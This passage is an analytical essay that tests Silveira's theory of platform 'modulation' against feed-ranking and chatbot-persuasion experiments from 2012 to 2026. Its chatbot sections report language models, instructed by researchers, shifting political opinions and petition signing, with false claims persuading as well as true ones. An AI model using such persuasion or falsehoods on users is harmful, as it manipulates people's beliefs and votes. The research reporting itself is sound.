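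Silveira's *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* (2025) describes today's AI as a "megamachine", the historian Lewis Mumford's term for vast centralised systems. Silveira writes that companies collect data incessantly partly because of a "belief" that more records of human behaviour will let them act more widely on populations and individuals. In his older theory, he asserted this power himself. He may still think the belief is true, but his newer claim is easier to defend because the belief can explain the collecting even if it is false.

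In the other remark, Silveira uses the word approvingly. He asks for technical systems with "modulation suited to local needs". He seems to mean systems that adjust to a community instead of making the community adjust to them. This is close to Hui's suggestion in 2015 that modulation could also serve resistance, though the work by Hui that Silveira relies on heavily in this article is a later book about machines and sovereignty. Silveira does not say how good modulation relates to the kind he had spent years criticising.

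His account of AI has weaknesses. He writes that existing systems perform only the specific tasks they were trained for, which was already out of date in 2025, when a single chatbot could write, translate and program. He discusses the energy, chips and data that ChatGPT consumes, but not how its answers affect the people who read them. This omission is surprising because he argued in 2018 that platforms could influence people without writing anything, whereas a chatbot's owner supplies the system that writes every sentence a user receives. Either his distinction between modulation and manipulation needs revising for chatbots, or chatbots involve both at once.

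Brazilian law has since developed on the question he raised in 2018 of how to make foreign platforms respect the Marco Civil. Article 19 of that law had generally protected platforms from liability for users' posts unless they disobeyed a court order to remove them. Medon (2025), in *Big Data, democracia participativa e o papel da Inteligência Artificial*, discusses platforms' responsibility after the Supreme Court ruled on the article's constitutionality. Liability affects which unlawful posts stay up, a much narrower matter than the order in which platforms show lawful ones. In January 2026, the issue of the Internet Steering Committee's magazine that carried Prescott's *Brasil no radar da IA* (2026) reported that the committee was proposing principles for legislation on social networks.

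Silveira's recent complaints about Brazilian policy are about data storage. He writes in 2025 that Brazil has a data-protection law but does not require even government data to stay in the country, and that the finance ministry has a plan to attract foreign data centres but none to build public ones. In the 2026 interview he adds that the "sovereign clouds" American companies sell are not sovereign, because their machines are subject to United States law wherever they are. He may well be right about the clouds, but moving servers would not change what anyone sees in their feed. A Brazilian company with its data centre in São Paulo could rank posts for profit as Facebook does.

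Silveira recognizes that local control would not end surveillance either. In the interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, he said that Brazilian state governments, including some led by the left, had adopted facial recognition, and that teachers in Paraná had to photograph children to record attendance. He passes several camera posts when he leaves home, and fears what "enemies who might be in power" could do with the recordings. He therefore prefers the "popular digital sovereignty" of the homeless and landless workers' movements, in which communities as well as the state would control the technology.

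He never uses the word "modulation" in the interview. His most vivid example of control is a camera that mistakes one person for another. He says that in his own middle-class district many police would come, but probably nothing would happen to an older white man, while on the poor outskirts of the city the same mistake could be fatal.

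## What experiments show about feeds, profiles and chatbots, 2012 to 2026

Many studies published since 2012 bear on Silveira's second claim, that controlling what people see changes what they think and do. None was designed to test Silveira's argument, and most measured something narrower than he had in mind, such as the words people used over a week or an answer on a 100-point scale.

### The evidence available in 2018

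For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users without asking them. Software randomly withheld posts with positive words from one group and posts with negative words from another, and each group had its own control group. This is nearly a pure case of modulation, since the company changed only which posts people saw.

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. Section 6.2.1, *Emotional Contagion*, of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit* describes these changes as slight, and Kramer put the average at about one fewer emotional word per thousand. The direction of the effect supports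 Silveira, but the effect was so small that only a huge sample could have revealed it. Word use is also an uncertain guide to mood, because people whose friends seem gloomy may keep their good news to themselves.

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported that software could judge personality from Facebook "likes". *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* recounts that, with 300 likes, the software came closer than a user's spouse to the user's own answers on a personality questionnaire. Carla Oliveira relied on psychometric findings of this kind in her chapter, and they support Silveira's second step, building the profile.

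In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues tried to show that profiles can also change behaviour, using Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than unmatched ones. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses a target group, but Facebook's software decides who in that group sees each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The people who saw the matched version may therefore have been more likely to buy from the start. The objection weakens the evidence for Silveira's second claim but illustrates his first, because Facebook's control over who saw each advertisement spoiled the comparison.

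Later experiments have used political advertisements. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* builds on a finding that people judge such advertisements more persuasive when they match their own level of openness. It reports that this advantage persists when people are warned about the targeting. But people may judge an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote.

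The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, sold itself on these methods. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the firm's success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities, and a British parliamentary committee concluded that such targeting contributed to a "democratic crisis". The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, closed its investigation in 2020 and reported that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software, and that some people inside the firm had doubted their accuracy. The scandal showed that companies could obtain and misuse personal data on a large scale, but the evidence that this changed votes was mainly the firm's own marketing.

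A much better test of political advertising took place during the 2020 US election. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the vote. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. However, they removed both sides' advertisements, whose effects may have been cancelling each other out.

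### Turning the ranking off

That experiment belonged to a larger collaboration between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics. In the same collaboration, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested feed ranking by showing randomly chosen users the newest posts first and leaving the others with the usual ranked feed. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. This test ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

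*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that showing posts in date order on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. People also spent much less time on both Facebook and Instagram. Yet their political knowledge, turnout and hostility to the other party did not change significantly. In related experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds and cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in others. Neither change measurably affected political attitudes.

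Meta changed people's feeds for three months during a bitter election, and their politics stayed roughly the same. The political scientist Kevin Munger hoped these results would be "the nail in the coffin" for criticisms of "the algorithm" based on mechanisms that, in his view, do not exist. The results do count against the bolder claims in Silveira's chapter.

During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal ranking to limit false stories about voter fraud, so the control group's feed changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Meta data to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the date-order feed,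 and these temporary changes may account for a good part of that gap. This comparison is rough, because the two teams define "untrustworthy" differently and the dates only partly overlap.

The dispute is mostly about whether Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation, and it bears less directly on attitudes. If the emergency ranking was milder than usual, the experiment, which compared it with date order, could have missed effects that the usual ranking has. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. The episode is also good evidence for Silveira's first claim, because Meta could change what news American users saw at short notice, and the public still doesn't know when it made most of the changes or what each one did.

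### Turning the ranking on

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran an experiment without a platform's help. Before the 2024 US election, they recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter), who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The study lasted ten days, and for the last seven the extension moved posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. One group saw 91 per cent fewer such posts and another saw 23 per cent more, each compared with its own control group.

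Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, from 0 to 100. The group that saw fewer hostile posts was 2.1 points warmer than its controls, and the group that saw more was 2.5 points colder. The researchers equate this with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The first estimate is quite uncertain, with a range from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Anger and sadness shifted by about four or five points while people were scrolling, but not detectably in the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

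In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking X itself used in the summer of 2023. They paid American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the date-order feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter of participants had been using the date-order feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

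Switching from date order to the ranked feed moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, about an eighth of the typical spread between people. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, against 20 per cent of those who stayed on date order. Party loyalty and hostility to the other side did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to date order had no significant effect on any of these political views.

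Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with date order, X's ranking showed more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in the date-ordered feed. Those who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably already followed such accounts, and turning the ranking off did not undo those choices. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect. A rival explanation for the difference is that people who had chosen date order differed from the rest in some way the survey missed, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

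The results may also differ because a date-order feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it brought more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and the two may have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one thing, by a large amount, which may be why they shifted hostility between the parties and Gauthier and colleagues did not. People also change their opinion of a current investigation more easily than they change their party. Finally, X in 2023 had different owners and ranking rules from Facebook in 2020.

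Together, the feed experiments support a weak version of Silveira's second claim. Control over what people see can move some opinions a little, at least when the change is concentrated or new. The mechanism on X only partly matches the one he described. The ranking pushed news organisations out of view, which fits his "shortening of the world". But it also introduced people to strangers, like the Johnson in Facebook's patent, and the lasting part of the effect depended on users deciding to follow those strangers.

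### Chatbots and the value of a profile

In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported that conversations with chatbots could shift voters' preferences between candidates. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a given position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement when told simply to be persuasive, and 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence. In a follow-up with one of the models, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

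These experiments also measured how much personal data adds to persuasion. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with those answers and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Silveira's four steps begin with getting to know the person precisely, but in these experiments personalisation added about 4 per cent of what the best instructions achieved without personal data.

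This result has two limits. First, a few survey answers are much less data than the years of clicks and searches a platform holds. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting and cites a suggestion that personality traits or moral values might work better than demographic facts. Second, a chatbot without a profile still responds to what the person has just said, and conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. So continual adjustment, Deleuze's idea of modulation, may well matter even if a profile compiled in advance adds little.

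Effects on behaviour have to be measured separately from effects on opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to talk to a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition. The chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

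Silveira writes of leading people's "behaviour or opinion" as if one method worked for both. In these experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A profile might therefore be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to say to them, which would be much closer to what he meant by modulation. The researchers did not test that directly.

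Later in 2026, the same group's *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans. In the study, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, and AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

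When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also been paid to take part in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a political campaign that much attention without being paid.

### When the company supplies the words

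AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and some users bring chatbots into public arguments, so users no longer supply all the content that platforms distribute. By Silveira's definitions, a chatbot that persuades someone in a private conversation manipulates them, because it produces the message.

Yet the company only trains the model and gives it general instructions, and the model writes a different message for each person. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how much they persuaded people. An owner can thus change a chatbot's influence on everyone without writing any messages or consulting a profile. The owner is more like Simondon's engineer, who sets the grid's steady voltage before any signal arrives, than like a propagandist. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn in their 2026 comparison with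 experts that suppliers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

It seems best to keep both words, "manipulate" and "modulate", and to accept that one company can now do both in a single step. For part of *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote a separate advertisement for each participant, based on a personality test taken months earlier. There were no existing messages to select from, so deciding what a person would see meant deciding what the advertisement would say. The distinction between manipulating and modulating still works for a feed of posts by other people.

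In the chatbot experiments on opinion, message content explains much more of the measured influence than personal data does. Silveira's view that distribution matters more than the message therefore does not extend to chatbots.

### Could the experiments be missing the main effect?

A defender of Silveira can reply that he was describing a whole society, and that a short experiment on individuals cannot detect effects at that scale. If researchers give one person a date-order feed, that person's friends still have ranked feeds and pass on what they find there. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues acknowledged this problem and also acknowledged that three months may be too short. Politicians and newspapers also adapt to ranking. If ranking rewards angry headlines and editors write more of them, both groups in an experiment will read angrier headlines, and the comparison will show no difference.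 Even an effect of a point or two could decide a close election if it reached enough voters.

The reasoning is sound, but it explains only how experiments could miss a large effect, not why we should think there is one. Effects can also shrink at scale. Rival campaigns may cancel each other out, and most of a chatbot's influence fades unless somebody repeats the conversation. The reply is worth taking seriously only if its defenders can say what they would expect to observe.

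Researchers could switch whole towns or networks of friends to a different feed and leave others as they are. If the defender is right, this should change opinions more than switching the same number of scattered individuals. Researchers could also compare places where a platform introduces ranking at different times, looking at what newspapers and politicians publish as well as what voters think. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether provide partial evidence, since they remove more than the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in 2018. Deactivation before the 2020 election lowered reported support for Trump, but that result missed the researchers' preset significance threshold.

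All of this would require platforms to disclose major changes to their ranking, as Bagchi and colleagues recommend. Without this disclosure, researchers who see opinion shift across a country cannot tell whether the feed changed first.
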